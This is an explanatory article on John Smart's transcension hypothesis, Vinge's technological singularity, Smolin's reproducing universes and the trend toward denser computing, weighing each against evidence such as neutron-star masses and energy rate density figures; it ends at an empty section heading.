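# The transcension hypothesis and the claim that the far future lies beyond human understanding

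## Two ideas about where advanced intelligence goes

In the transcension hypothesis, the American futurist John M. Smart proposes that advanced civilizations, with rare exceptions at most, move into ever smaller and denser forms of computing and end up in states much like black holes, out of everyone else's sight. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the related idea that once minds smarter than ours exist, humans can no longer foresee what follows and perhaps could not grasp it if they saw it. People conflate Smart's idea about where intelligence goes with Vinge's idea about what humans can know of it, probably in part because both men found their early readers in the same small circle of futurists and took their imagery from black holes.

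### The silent sky

Smart offers transcension partly as an answer to the Fermi paradox. The Milky Way has some 200 to 400 billion stars, many of them far older than the Sun. Even slow ships, of a kind humans can almost build, could carry a civilization across the galaxy in 5 to 50 million years, a short time for a galaxy more than ten billion years old. If technological life is at all common, some of it should have reached Earth by now or become visible from a distance, but astronomers have found no convincing sign of it. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was.

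How puzzling the silence is depends on what civilizations do as they advance. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked them by total energy use. A Type I civilization uses about 4 × 10¹² watts, roughly what humanity consumed at the time. Type II uses the output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III the output of a galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷. Later writers often raise Type I to all the sunlight that falls on a planet. Steady growth closes even these wide gaps quickly. Humanity now uses around 2 × 10¹³ watts, and at one percent growth a year it would reach Type II in about three thousand years.

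A civilization can move up Kardashev's scale only by acquiring more matter and starlight. The scale is based on the expansion hypothesis, the expectation that at least some advanced civilizations spread through space and use ever more of both. Such civilizations would be easy to detect because they would have to give off the energy they used as heat. The hypothesis requires only some civilizations to expand, so to reject it Smart has to argue that almost none do.

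Expansion also has a limit. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) that even at the speed of light *c*, a civilization can reach a volume of at most 4πc³t³/3 in time *t*. That volume grows with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually outgrows a cube. Growth in knowledge or culture is less obviously tied to volume. If advanced civilizations want computation, and territory is only one way to get it, Kardashev's scale may be measuring the wrong thing. Smart's hypothesis starts from roughly that suspicion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) replies that a civilization could pursue both computation and expansion, keeping most of its activity in efficient computers at home while sending cheap probes and archives to nearby stars.

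### Horizons and singularities

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing can escape, not even light. Its boundary is called the event horizon. If the black hole has mass *M* and does not rotate, the horizon is a sphere of radius 2GM/c², where *G* is the gravitational constant. The radius is about three kilometres for the mass of the Sun and nine millimetres for the mass of the Earth.

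Light and matter can cross a black hole's horizon only inward, so someone inside could still see light arriving from the outside universe but could send nothing back. The horizon is not a solid surface, and a traveller entering a very large black hole would cross it without noticing. The horizon hides whatever happens inside, but the black hole's mass still pulls on neighbouring stars and gas as it did before.

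At the singularity, deep inside a black hole, the equations of general relativity give infinite curvature. Most physicists read this as a sign that the theory no longer applies there.

In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and an approaching singularity in human history "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, tied the word to one cause, the creation of minds smarter than human ones, and described the result as a point where "our old models must be discarded". Five years later Vinge explained that he did not mean that anything becomes infinite. He took the metaphor from general relativity, and through it from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

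Vinge's idea is in some ways closer to a black hole's horizon than to its singularity. An article at Science 2.0, a science blogging site, distinguishes an "infinite singularity", in which a measurable quantity such as computing speed goes to infinity, from a "horizon singularity", which is a threshold. It adds that physicists once confused the same two things in black holes. The reference pages of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, list Vinge's version under "Event Horizon School".

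A prediction horizon, meaning a point in time past which people cannot make useful forecasts, is only partly like the event horizon of a black hole. An event horizon blocks signals however long an outside observer waits. A prediction horizon blocks only inference, and anyone still around when the date arrives can see what happened. Vinge's argument involves no actual black holes, whereas Smart proposes that they are where advanced intelligence goes.

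### Unobservable, unpredictable, incomprehensible

People who say that the far future lies beyond human understanding may mean that an advanced mind is unobservable, unpredictable or incomprehensible. It is unobservable if no signal or trace of it reaches us. It is unpredictable if nobody can do better than guess in advance what it will do. It is incomprehensible if we could have all the evidence, along with patient explanations, and still fail to understand it.

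Something can be unobservable, unpredictable or incomprehensible without being either of the other two. NASA last picked up a signal from the Pioneer 10 space probe in January 2003. Nobody can observe the probe now, but engineers know how it works and can calculate where it is. A lottery machine tumbles its balls in full view by a simple mechanism, but nobody can predict the winning numbers. A dog watches its owner leave on weekday mornings and learns quite reliably when to wait at the door, but it will never understand what a salary is.

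Smart asserts that advanced civilizations become unobservable, but he comes close to denying that they are beyond human understanding. In *The transcension hypothesis*, Smart (2012) treats most processes in the universe as unpredictable and a few as predictable, in the way that an embryo's growth is, and he counts the inward turn among those few. His hypothesis is therefore a forecast about minds far beyond ours. If nothing about such minds were predictable, nobody could have grounds for believing it. So although the two ideas seem to support each other, Smart's hypothesis conflicts with the strongest form of Vinge's claim.

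Smart's position on comprehension is less clear. In *What is the Singularity?*, an introduction for newcomers, Smart (2001) reports a proposal that events after the singularity must be "future-incomprehensible" to existing humanity, and adds "though we disagree". He later writes that people who stay purely biological will lose any meaningful grasp of a world run by computers, and that only a move to "transhumanity" would spare them this. These remarks are consistent only if the barrier is unaided human biology and people can get past it by changing themselves.

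### Where the ideas met

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson set up an online symposium on Vinge's idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who wanted humans to overcome their biological limits.

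One of the thirteen was the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who passed on a division of the subject that he had from Sandberg. Sandberg had found three different things going by the name of singularity:

- **Transcension**: people change, by augmenting themselves or by copying their minds into computers, into something completely different and unknowable.
- **Inflexion point**: the S-shaped curve of progress passes its steepest stretch and begins to level off.
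- **Prediction horizon**, or "the Wall": a date after which people cannot predict or understand much of what is going on, because it has become too strange.

Unlike the others, the inflexion point makes the future calmer. Sandberg later wrote it as a logistic equation, X′ = r(K − X)X, in which *X* is knowledge, *r* a growth rate and *K* the most that anyone could ever know. Growth looks exponential while *X* is small, is fastest when *X* is half of *K*, and slows toward zero as *X* nears *K*. Someone living around the midpoint would see the fastest change in history and might well mistake it for the start of unlimited growth.

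Transcension and the prediction horizon are easier to confuse. Broderick thought they resemble each other only because of our ignorance, and that seems right, since transcension is a change in what exists and the horizon is a limit on what people know beforehand. The wording of the horizon ("predict or understand") also joins two claims, one of which could be true without the other. None of the three ideas involves anyone disappearing from view. Smart added the disappearance, whereas transcension in Sandberg's sense could happen in plain sight. Sandberg thought transcension was the most dangerous of the three to think with, because discussions of it so often stop at the claim that nobody can say anything about the world afterwards.

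Vinge replied that the prediction horizon was part of what he had wanted to convey. Another commentator, Peter McCluskey, proposed replacing "singularity" with "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge liked "the transcendence", which doesn't suggest infinity, though he worried a little about its religious overtones.

Some of the commentators already distinguished unpredictability from incomprehensibility. The physicist Michael Nielsen observed that understanding something does not mean being able to predict it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the converse point that people could predict a good deal of what posthumans do, even though they might be no more able to understand what it is like to be a posthuman than a goldfish is to understand human life. He predicted that a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task, would send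 a spherical wave of colonization into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

That is the strongest form of the expansion hypothesis, and Bostrom used it to argue against Vinge's suggestion that the Fermi paradox arises because alien civilizations past their own singularity are too weird for us to interact with. Vinge did not press the suggestion hard. In his reply to the novelist David Brin, he wrote that if intelligence tends to destroy itself, that would explain the paradox better than the singularity does. But in his reply to Nielsen, he wondered whether superintelligences might want to live in different places from us, and might prefer "the higher data rates possible on the surface of a neutron star". A neutron star is the collapsed core of a dead star, heavier than the Sun and about the size of a city. Vinge was suggesting, in an aside, that the best place for a very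 advanced mind might be somewhere small and extremely dense. He added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in our domains, which would undermine the idea as an explanation for why we see no aliens.

By 2009 Sandberg had expanded his list of meanings of "singularity" from three to nine. Transcension no longer had its own entry. The closest was "phase transition", a shift to new forms of organization, such as posthuman or artificial intelligences succeeding humanity. Sandberg listed Smart under accelerating change and Vinge under the prediction horizon. He complained that writers merge elements that will probably occur together but don't have to.

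### The hypothesis in print

Edge's *John Smart*, a short profile, describes Smart as a "developmental systems theorist" who in 1999 started SingularityWatch.com, a website about the accelerating pace of change. He traces the hypothesis to a text from 2000. Its first widely noticed version was a 2002 paper on the Fermi paradox and "universal transcension", which Williams (2022), in *episode 3 the transcension hypothesis*, treats as the original proposal. In *Practical Cosmology*, a mailing-list post from June 2002, Prisco (2002) summarized the argument as saying that soon after a civilization learns to contact others or to expand, it also learns to leave space-time for a more attractive environment, and does so. Prisco found the argument interesting but preferred other explanations, including a galactic communication network based on undiscovered physics.

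The word "transcension" did not yet have a settled meaning. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, used it for humanity's own coming transition, a sense close to Sandberg's and unrelated to missing aliens. In 2008 Smart published a longer statement of his idea, the essay *Evo Devo Universe?*, and he and the philosopher Clément Vidal founded a research community around its theme, that the universe both evolves and develops. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, classed the idea as a variation on one from the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. In 2021 Smart recalled first presenting it at an academic venue in 2010, at a Royal Society conference. The fullest version appeared in the journal *Acta Astronautica* in September 2012. The idea still has supporters. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026), a preprint from July, attributes the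 silence to an "unconstrained transcension" of advanced intelligences, whereas Smart had described a constrained one.

Smart's 2012 paper, *The transcension hypothesis*, is the version most people cite. Its title says that sufficiently advanced civilizations "invariably" leave our universe, but in the abstract Smart allows that some may resist and stay in ordinary space. He calls these "developmental failures" and expects them to be "statistically very rare", just as failures are rare late in an organism's life cycle. He then returns to absolute wording, "without exception", when he discusses radio leaking from young planets. By 2021 he had softened the wording, writing that advanced intelligence "may be" fated to go inward. The difference matters for the Fermi paradox because "invariably" would account for a completely empty sky, whereas "very rare" leaves a few civilizations in ordinary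 space, and a single one that kept expanding could fill a galaxy.

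## The argument that the universe develops like an organism

Smart argues that the universe develops much as an animal does, and that the inward turn is one stage of its development. He uses this idea to explain why civilizations that never meet should nearly all end up the same way. Shared physical laws are not enough to explain it, because they seem to let a civilization build starships as easily as stay at home. He made the case at length in his 2008 essay *Evo Devo Universe?*, which Dick and Lupisella (2009) published in *Cosmos and Culture*, a volume in NASA's history series.

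### Evolution, development and twins

Biologists use "evolution" for change in populations over many generations and "development" for the growth of a single organism from a fertilized egg. Development is highly repeatable. Chicken eggs hatch after about 21 days, and the embryos form their organs in the same order every time. Evolution is much less repeatable, and nobody could have predicted chickens from the first fish. Since the 1990s, biologists in a field called evo-devo have studied how the two processes affect each other. How an embryo grows limits which mutations can produce a living animal, and the mutations that survive slowly change how embryos grow.

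Smart broadens "evolution" and "development" to cover any complex system. He calls a process evolutionary if it is random, creative and divergent, and developmental if it is directional, convergent and predictable, at least statistically, given enough cases or the right theory. A system that does both undergoes evolutionary development. Biologists treat natural selection as part of evolution, but Smart treats it as the result of variation and development interacting. On these definitions, calling the inward turn "developmental" only means that it is predictable and convergent. The label is not evidence, so the argument depends on the comparison with organisms.

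Smart's favourite illustration is a pair of identical twins. They start with the same genes and are alike in looks, rate of maturing, lifespan and many psychological traits, but their fingerprints and the fine wiring of their brains differ. Development determines the broad outcome but leaves the details to chance. Similarly, Smart expects that most species on two Earth-like planets would differ, but that certain body plans and abilities would appear on both.

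Twins resemble each other because they share a genome that selection has shaped over billions of years to build one kind of body, whereas two planets share only the laws of physics and some chemistry. Even a shared genome doesn't guarantee the same body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolution and Development* describes developmental plasticity, in which the same genes produce different normal forms in different environments. A female honeybee larva, for example, becomes a queen or a worker depending on what it eats. One pair of twins that Smart pictures differ in overall build because one was malnourished at birth.

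Smart puts the developmental share of an organism's genes at 2 to 5 percent. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, for example, perhaps 2 to 3 percent of 13,000 genes belong to the toolkit that directs development. These genes change very little over evolutionary time, because a mutation in them usually kills or cripples the embryo. Smart derives a "95/5 rule" from this and similar cases, which holds that roughly 95 percent of what creates and controls a complex system is local and unpredictable, and roughly 5 percent is systemic and predictable. He writes that the reasons for the rule are "presently unclear to this author".

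Smart can use the rule to explain why historians haven't found laws of long-range social change, since a 5 percent signal would be easy to lose in 95 percent noise. But the rule also makes his view harder to test, because he can assign any surprise in history to the 95 percent. Counting slime-mould genes can't establish whether a civilization's turn inward is predictable, like an organism's body plan, or unpredictable, like its fingerprints.

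### From the embryo to the cosmos

In the larger analogy, the Big Bang is a germinating seed and the expanding universe is the embryo. Smart lists the stages of an animal's life cycle as birth, growth, maturation, courtship, reproduction, senescence and death, and asks how many of them the universe goes through. Some fit fairly easily. The universe had a beginning, it has grown more complicated in places, and its stars will eventually burn out, but nobody has observed it reproduce. Smart also describes five levels, which are physics, chemistry, life, society and technology, and suggests that each level emerges from the one below in every universe like ours.

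Smart's best evidence for predictable stages is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution. Fish, dolphins and extinct marine reptiles all evolved streamlined bodies and fins because those shapes move efficiently through water. Smart relies heavily on the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who has collected many such cases, including eyes, jointed limbs and tool use. Smart also points to Richard Lenski's long-running experiment on *E. coli* bacteria as a way to test how repeatable evolution is. The results so far are mixed. Lenski started twelve populations from the same ancestor. All of them came to grow faster in their flasks, but only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after more than 30,000 generations. Technological civilization looks more like the citrate case, because only one lineage on Earth has produced it.

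Smart argues that progress toward the end state grows more robust with time, which he calls developmental immunity. He needs this claim to conclude that almost every civilization gets there, because the earlier argument shows only that some stages are predictable. He again models the claim on embryos. Evo Devo Universe, the research community that Smart helped to found, gives the rate of spontaneous loss in human pregnancy as 40 percent in week 1 and 0.1 percent in week 42. The community sees a parallel in Earth's history, where complexity has increased at an accelerating and "curiously smooth" rate, on planetary timescales, through every mass extinction. If the parallel holds, very few civilizations close to the inward turn will fail, just as very few pregnancies fail close to term. Smart therefore expects civilizations that stay in ordinary space to be rare.

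The pregnancy figures don't fit the comparison neatly, because the risk of stillbirth rises again in the last weeks, which is one reason doctors induce overdue births. Organisms also stop growing sturdier once they mature. Smart himself cites the theory that bodies are disposable, which holds that selection protects the cells that pass on genes but does little to repair the rest, so adults age and die. An organism is robust only to the extent that robustness helped its ancestors reproduce.

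Selection is therefore the most important part of the analogy. Embryos develop reliably because, over hundreds of millions of years, those that didn't left no descendants. Some things do pass through predictable stages without selection, such as stars, whose life histories depend largely on their mass. But a civilization is far more complex than a star, and if the universe happened only once, selection could not have shaped it to bring civilizations reliably to a particular end, so Smart's argument requires universes to reproduce.

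### Smolin's reproducing universes

The physicist Lee Smolin had already proposed such universes in a 1992 paper, for reasons that had nothing to do with missing aliens. Physicists can measure the masses of the elementary particles and the strengths of the forces, but no theory tells them why these numbers have the values they do. There are about twenty or thirty of them, depending on who counts, and small changes in several would leave a universe without stars or chemistry. Smolin's answer, cosmological natural selection, has four steps:

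- Matter falling into a black hole does not end in a singularity. It "bounces" and expands into a new region of space and time, whose inhabitants would call the bounce their Big Bang.
- The new universe inherits its parent's constants with small random changes.
- Some constants lead to more black holes than others, and so to more offspring.
- After many generations, universes rich in black holes make up most of the population.

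More fertile universes can come to predominate without anything killing off the less fertile ones. Suppose that one type leaves ten offspring and another leaves eleven, and that each breeds true. After a hundred generations, the second type outnumbers the first by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly fourteen thousand to one. A typical universe should therefore have constants close to a peak of black hole production, and almost any small change to them should lower the number of black holes. According to Smart, by the mid-1990s Smolin had tested this prediction with simple models for eight of about twenty constants and found our universe well placed for producing black holes. Life is a by-product in this account. Carbon and oxygen help gas clouds cool and form the massive stars that later collapse into black holes, and living things happen to be made of the same elements.

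Both the bounce and the inheritance are conjectures. Some calculations in loop quantum gravity, Smolin's own field, replace the singularity with a bounce. The cosmologist Stephon Alexander, who calls the idea beautiful, told Smithsonian magazine for *Earth's Organisms Developed Via Evolution* that quantum gravity is "the only game in town" for explaining how laws pass from one universe to the next. Physicists don't yet have a finished theory of quantum gravity.

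### Weighing neutron stars

Smolin named an observation that would prove him wrong, which few multiverse theorists have done. When a massive star runs out of fuel, its core collapses into a neutron star, or into a black hole if the remnant is above a certain mass. The lower this limit, the more black holes a universe makes.

The limit depends on how strongly matter resists compression at several times the density of an atomic nucleus. The physicists Gerald Brown and Hans Bethe argued that at about three times nuclear density, particles called kaons would collect in the core. The kaons would make the matter easier to compress and lower the limit to about 1.5 times the mass of the Sun. Whether they form depends on their mass, which depends on the mass of the strange quark, one of the unexplained constants.

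The strange quark has almost no effect on chemistry or on how stars form, so selection could have adjusted its mass solely in ways that produce more black holes. Smolin therefore predicted that neutron stars have kaon cores and a low maximum mass. In a critical review of the theory, *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?*, the philosopher Rüdiger Vaas notes that the test has another advantage, because our existence cannot explain a favourable value for the strange quark's mass, which could vary widely without preventing life.

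Smolin has given two different mass limits for neutron stars. In *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories* (1997), he wrote that a pulsar (a spinning neutron star that sends out regular pulses) above 2.5 solar masses would refute him. In *The status of cosmological natural selection* (2006), he put the predicted maximum at about 1.6, which seemed safe because all the well-measured neutron stars then lay between 1.3 and 1.45. He based the 1.6 figure on the kaon theory, while 2.5 seems to have been a mass that would rule out every version of the argument. Brown, Lee and Rho (2008) were stricter, writing in *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection* that a star of about two solar masses or more would put the whole chain of reasoning, including Smolin's hypothesis, in serious doubt or simply falsify it.

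Astronomers reported such a star in 2010, at 1.97 solar masses. Smolin kept the theory. In *A perspective on the landscape problem* (2012), he judged the new mass "just inside" the range that kaon cores allow, but said that a confirmed star of about 2.4 solar masses would contradict the prediction.

The current record holder, the pulsar PSR J0952−0607, is close to that figure. It spins 707 times a second and is slowly destroying its small companion star. In *PSR J0952-0607*, Romani, Beleznay and colleagues (2025) measured its mass at 2.35 ± 0.11 solar masses, reducing the uncertainty from 0.17. They conclude that the maximum mass of a neutron star is above 2.27 solar masses at one-sigma confidence and above 2.12 at three-sigma. They add that systematic errors remain possible but should be modest.

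Some candidates are heavier, but their masses or identities are uncertain. *The Orbit and Companion of PSR J1622-0315* (2024) gives a best value of 2.3 solar masses for another pulsar, with an uncertainty of 0.4. *Bayesian inferences on covariant density functionals from multimessenger astrophysical data* (2025) lists two objects that could each be a very heavy neutron star or a very light black hole. The companion of the pulsar PSR J0514−4002E has between 2.09 and 2.71 solar masses, and the lighter object in the gravitational-wave event GW190814 had about 2.59. If the second was a neutron star, its mass exceeded even the 1997 limit.

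The 2006 prediction has failed by a wide margin. The heaviest well-measured pulsar is within half an error bar of the looser 2012 threshold, too close to tell whether it is above or below. Smolin's defenders can still question how much the test was worth. *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes* (2024) argues that kaon cores would have added few black holes anyway, since black holes left by stars range from about one to a hundred solar masses and the limit affects only the bottom of that range. But Vaas estimates that there would be at least ten times fewer black holes without kaon cores. Even if the smaller estimate is right, selection favors small gains, as the case of ten offspring against eleven shows, so a missed gain still counts against the theory.

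Smolin's other tests are less clear-cut. Stronger ripples in the density of the early universe would have produced many black holes directly, so he had to explain why selection left the ripples weak. His explanation works only if inflation, the rapid expansion thought to have followed the Big Bang, is of the simplest type. In that case, raising the parameter that strengthens the ripples also shortens inflation, which leaves an exponentially smaller universe with fewer black holes overall. In 2006 the observations agreed with this.

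Smolin also predicted little early star formation. The James Webb Space Telescope has since found galaxies that formed earlier and faster than astronomers expected from standard models. The Irish novelist Julian Gough counts this as a success for the theory that universes evolve. In July 2022, four days before the telescope's first data release, he predicted that giant black holes would form first, directly from collapsing gas, and that galaxies would quickly grow around them. Unless Gough and Smolin mean different things by "early", the two predictions can hardly both count in the theory's favor. Alexander adds that the standard framework might account for the early galaxies too.

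### Giving intelligence a part

Smolin's theory, even if correct, implies nothing about civilizations. Stars form black holes without the help of intelligent life, so intelligence is an accident that selection does not favor. Several writers have tried to find a role for intelligence in this process.

The mathematician Louis Crane suggested in 1994 that advanced civilizations would learn to make black holes, for energy among other things. If so, universes whose constants permit intelligent life would have extra offspring, and over many generations such universes would become common. Crane called this the meduso-anthropic principle, after the medusa stage of jellyfish, because universes and civilizations would produce each other in turn, as the two very different forms of a jellyfish do. A year later, the cosmologist Edward Harrison proposed that the ultimate aim of intelligence might be to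 create universes fit for intelligence.

James Gardner, a complexity theorist, went further in his 2003 book *Biocosm*. In his "selfish biocosm" hypothesis, a universe copies itself through highly evolved intelligence, and earlier minds probably designed ours. Smart agrees that intelligence takes part but thinks Gardner gives it too much control, because no organism redesigns its own development, and an animal that made large changes to its embryonic genes would usually have no living young. In the essay in Dick and Lupisella, he expects the minds at the end of a universe to make only small improvements to the next one, so any minds that came before our universe would be our ancestors rather than our gods. They would be working within a cycle that they did not create and could not fully understand.

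In Smolin's theory, new universes begin in black holes. Smart adds the idea that black holes attract advanced minds for their computing power, so intelligence ends up where universes reproduce. On this view, a civilization that turns inward is part of a universe's germline, the line of cells that carries heredity forward, while one that spreads among the stars is more like a cell that has failed to respond to a developmental signal. If intelligence improves the next universe and the improvement is heritable, selection would favour universes whose civilizations reliably turn inward, which would justify the comparison with embryos.

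This argument faces a difficulty, because civilizations of the kind Smart describes would add few black holes to those that stars produce. Astronomers estimate that dead stars have left about 100 million black holes in the Milky Way. By Smart's guess, our galaxy, Andromeda and their small neighbours contain between two and two million civilizations. If each ended as a single black hole, intelligence would increase the number of black holes in the two large galaxies by around one percent at the top of that range, and by almost nothing near the bottom. Crane's civilizations could add more, because they might manufacture black holes in large numbers. Smart's would have to produce better universes than stars do, and nobody knows of a way to pass improvements through a black hole.

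Smart also departs from Smolin by expecting a universe tuned to make many black holes but "never a 'maximum'", because living things divide their energy between reproducing and maintaining their bodies. That would make the evidence from neutron stars less of a problem for his version. It would also remove the feature that made Smolin's theory testable, because a change of constants that would yield more black holes would no longer count against the theory.

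### One universe and one history

Biologists learned how embryos normally develop by observing thousands of them, but cosmologists have only one universe to observe. The cosmologist Jenny Wagner has compared the problem to "studying medicine on a single patient". There is also only one known civilization, and it has not reached the stage that Smart forecasts, so it is hard to predict from this one case whether civilizations normally reach that stage.

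Another problem with developmental immunity is that only survivors can examine their own history. Suppose a planet's life meets ten great crises, each with an even chance of ending it. About one such planet in a thousand comes through all ten, and its inhabitants look back on the same unbroken rise they would see if each crisis had carried a one percent risk. We therefore can't infer which kind of planet we live on from the fact that life on Earth survived its mass extinctions. How quickly life recovered is somewhat better evidence, because observers could exist after a slow recovery as well as a fast one. But asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions provide little evidence about dangers that a civilization creates for itself, and people have lived with nuclear weapons for less than a century.

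Smart anticipates this objection. He accepts that observers are a biased sample, but argues that the bias matters less if universes develop, because development would produce intelligent observers as reliably as an embryo produces a brain. "Let us grant that bias exists and move on", he writes. But this reply assumes that universes develop, which is the claim the smooth record was supposed to support. Observers in a developing universe would see a history like ours, but so would the few survivors in a dangerous one.

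His other defence is parsimony. Cells, societies and technologies all copy themselves with variations, and Smart includes stars, whose debris goes into new stars. He finds it simplest to suppose that the universe acquired its complexity in the same way. But it is risky to infer what is true of the whole from what is true of its parts. In a 1948 radio debate, Bertrand Russell pointed out that every man has a mother but the human race does not.

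Smart admits more openly than many who repeat the case that it is weak. He calls the developing universe a "just so" story and a "self-selected and suspicious fantasy" that should be kept at a distance until someone can evaluate it objectively. In *Humanity Rising*, Smart (2015) makes the central step conditional: if the universe is a system that cycles from seed to adult to reproduction and death, then it must have predictable futures. Evo Devo Universe warns its members about confirmation bias and asks them to try many definitions of complexity before they trust any curve of accelerating change.

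Smart expects the evidence to come from computer simulations. With enough processing power, researchers might vary the constants of simulated universes and draw up a family tree of the ones nearest to ours. Vaas thought that varying the laws of physics as well was "beyond any possibility of scientific investigation", but Smart replies that faster machines and better biology may change that. Such a simulation could show whether a population of universes would settle on constants like ours under given rules of inheritance. However, the programmers would have to invent those rules, because nobody has observed inheritance between universes.

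## The trend toward smaller and denser computing

Smart also bases an argument on measurable quantities. He thinks that the most complex systems have needed less and less space, time, energy and matter for each computation, and that this trend leads toward black holes. He calls the trend STEM compression, after the initials of the four quantities. The American designer Buckminster Fuller described part of it in 1938 as "ephemeralization", or doing ever more with less.

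In his chapter in Dick and Lupisella, Smart combines two trends under the name STEM compression. STEM efficiency means using fewer resources for each standard computation. STEM density means packing more activity into each gram, second or cubic centimetre. He treats the two as closely linked, although a device can gain in one and lose in the other.

### Space, time, energy and matter

Smart illustrates space compression by listing the places where the most complex things have appeared. The list starts with the early universe, which matter filled fairly evenly, and continues with galaxies, stars, planets around some of those stars, life on the surface of at least one planet, and cities. He expects intelligent machines to come next. Each place is much smaller than the one before, but part of this pattern is unavoidable, because anything that forms inside a galaxy has to be smaller than the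 galaxy. Smart also counts the internet as space compression, because it lets distant people interact almost at once. If a planet-wide network and a thumbnail-sized chip are both examples, it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

As evidence that the trend applies to time, Smart cites Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year and leaves about a dozen seconds for all of recorded history. He also cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who collected 15 lists of key events in the history of life and humanity and found that the events cluster toward the present. Smart concedes that choosing events is subjective but thinks the shared pattern is real. However, the people who drew up the lists all knew far more about recent events than about ancient ones, so they may well have listed printing and the computer separately while giving a billion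 years of bacterial chemistry a single entry.

The evidence for energy comes from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who calculated how much energy flows through each gram of systems ranging from galaxies to aircraft. Smart finds matter the hardest of the four to picture. One of his examples is DNA. A human cell fits about two metres of it into a nucleus a hundredth of a millimetre across. His best example is the microchip. The Intel 8080 of the 1970s had 6,000 transistors, and the Pentium II of the 1990s had 7.5 million. Nvidia's B200, a common chip in AI data centres in 2025 and 2026, has 208 billion.

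Smart accepts that the idea needs to become much more quantitative before anyone can validate it. There is good data on computer chips, but it covers less than a century and one kind of machine, while the claim covers all of cosmic history.

### Barrow's scale

The English cosmologist John Barrow proposed a ranking of civilizations in 1998 that runs in the opposite direction to Kardashev's. As Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, describes it, a civilization rises on Barrow's scale by learning to control smaller things:

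- **Type I**: objects of about its own size
- **Type II**: genes
- **Type III**: molecules
- **Type IV**: single atoms
- **Type V**: atomic nuclei
- **Type VI**: elementary particles
- **Type Omega**: the structure of space and time

Humans have edited genes since the 1970s and moved single atoms since 1989, but only in laboratories and a few at a time. Clément Vidal, Smart's co-founder at Evo Devo Universe, argues that there is more to explore at scales smaller than us than at larger ones. The observable universe is about 27 powers of ten larger than a person, while the Planck length, where current physics stops working, is about 35 powers of ten smaller.

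Counting in powers of ten overstates the room available at small scales, because physicists know of no stable structures smaller than an atomic nucleus that anyone could build with. Reaching smaller scales has also required larger equipment. Ernest Rutherford's group discovered the atomic nucleus with apparatus that fitted on a bench, while physicists who study the Higgs boson need a collider 27 kilometres around. A civilization can extend its reach to larger and smaller scales at the same time, as humans have done so far.

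### The Sun, a brain and an AI chip

Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, divides the energy that flows through a system each second by the system's mass. He writes the result as Φₘ and measures it in ergs per second per gram. One watt per kilogram equals 10,000 of these units.

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10³³ ergs a second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is only about 2 ergs per second per gram. It shines brightly because it is enormous. A human brain uses about 20 watts and weighs about 1.3 kilograms, so its energy rate density is about 150,000 ergs per second per gram, some 75,000 times the Sun's.

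The B200 draws about 1,000 watts. Its two pieces of silicon have a combined area of about 1,600 square millimetres and, at the usual thickness of a silicon wafer, weigh about 3 grams. Their energy rate density is therefore roughly 3.5 billion units, or 23,000 times that of a brain. But bare silicon can't compute without a power supply, memory, wiring and cooling. A complete Nvidia rack with 72 such chips draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs 1.36 tonnes, which gives about 880,000 units, only six times the figure for a brain.

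| System | Energy rate density (erg/s/g) | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Sun today | 2 | 1/75,000 |
| Typical plant | 900 | 1/170 |
| Sun near the end of its life | about 2,000 | 1/75 |
| Human brain | 150,000 | 1 |
| Laptop, about 2010 | 280,000 | 2 |
| AI rack with 72 chips | 880,000 | 6 |
| F-35 fighter jet | 82 million | 550 |
| B200 chip, silicon only | 3.5 billion | 23,000 |
| Pentium II, Chaisson's 2001 value | 100 billion | 670,000 |

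Smart puts the advantage of computers at a factor of ten million, and he reaches this figure in two ways. The first compares the speed of nerve signals, about 150 kilometres an hour, with that of electronic signals, which travel at the speed of light. This gives a ratio of about seven million. The second compares energy rate density, but it compares computers with human society instead of with a brain, and it uses 10¹² as the value for future computers. With the values in Chaisson's 2001 table, the energy rate density of a Pentium II is 200,000 times that of society and 670,000 times that of a brain.

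Even those ratios are doubtful. A Pentium II drew around 30 watts and its silicon weighed about a third of a gram, so its energy rate density was nearer one billion than 100 billion. One can reach the higher figure only by counting a thin surface layer, about 1 percent of the silicon. Similarly, the B200's energy rate density would be ten million times a brain's if one counted only the top two micrometres, where the transistors are, but a fair comparison would then leave out most of the brain's mass too.

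Chaisson has since given up on values for single chips. In *Energy Rate Density. II. Probing Further a New Complexity Metric* (2011), he calls it "probably futile" to calculate them because a chip, like a lone neuron, does nothing by itself. The older value still appears in popular writing. Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, used it to call the computer chip the most energetically active thing in the known universe. The value also matters to Smart's argument. He sees Chaisson's curve as nearly vertical today and takes this as a sign that a great transition is close, but without the chips, computers are only slightly above brains on that curve.

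### Heat, complexity and efficiency

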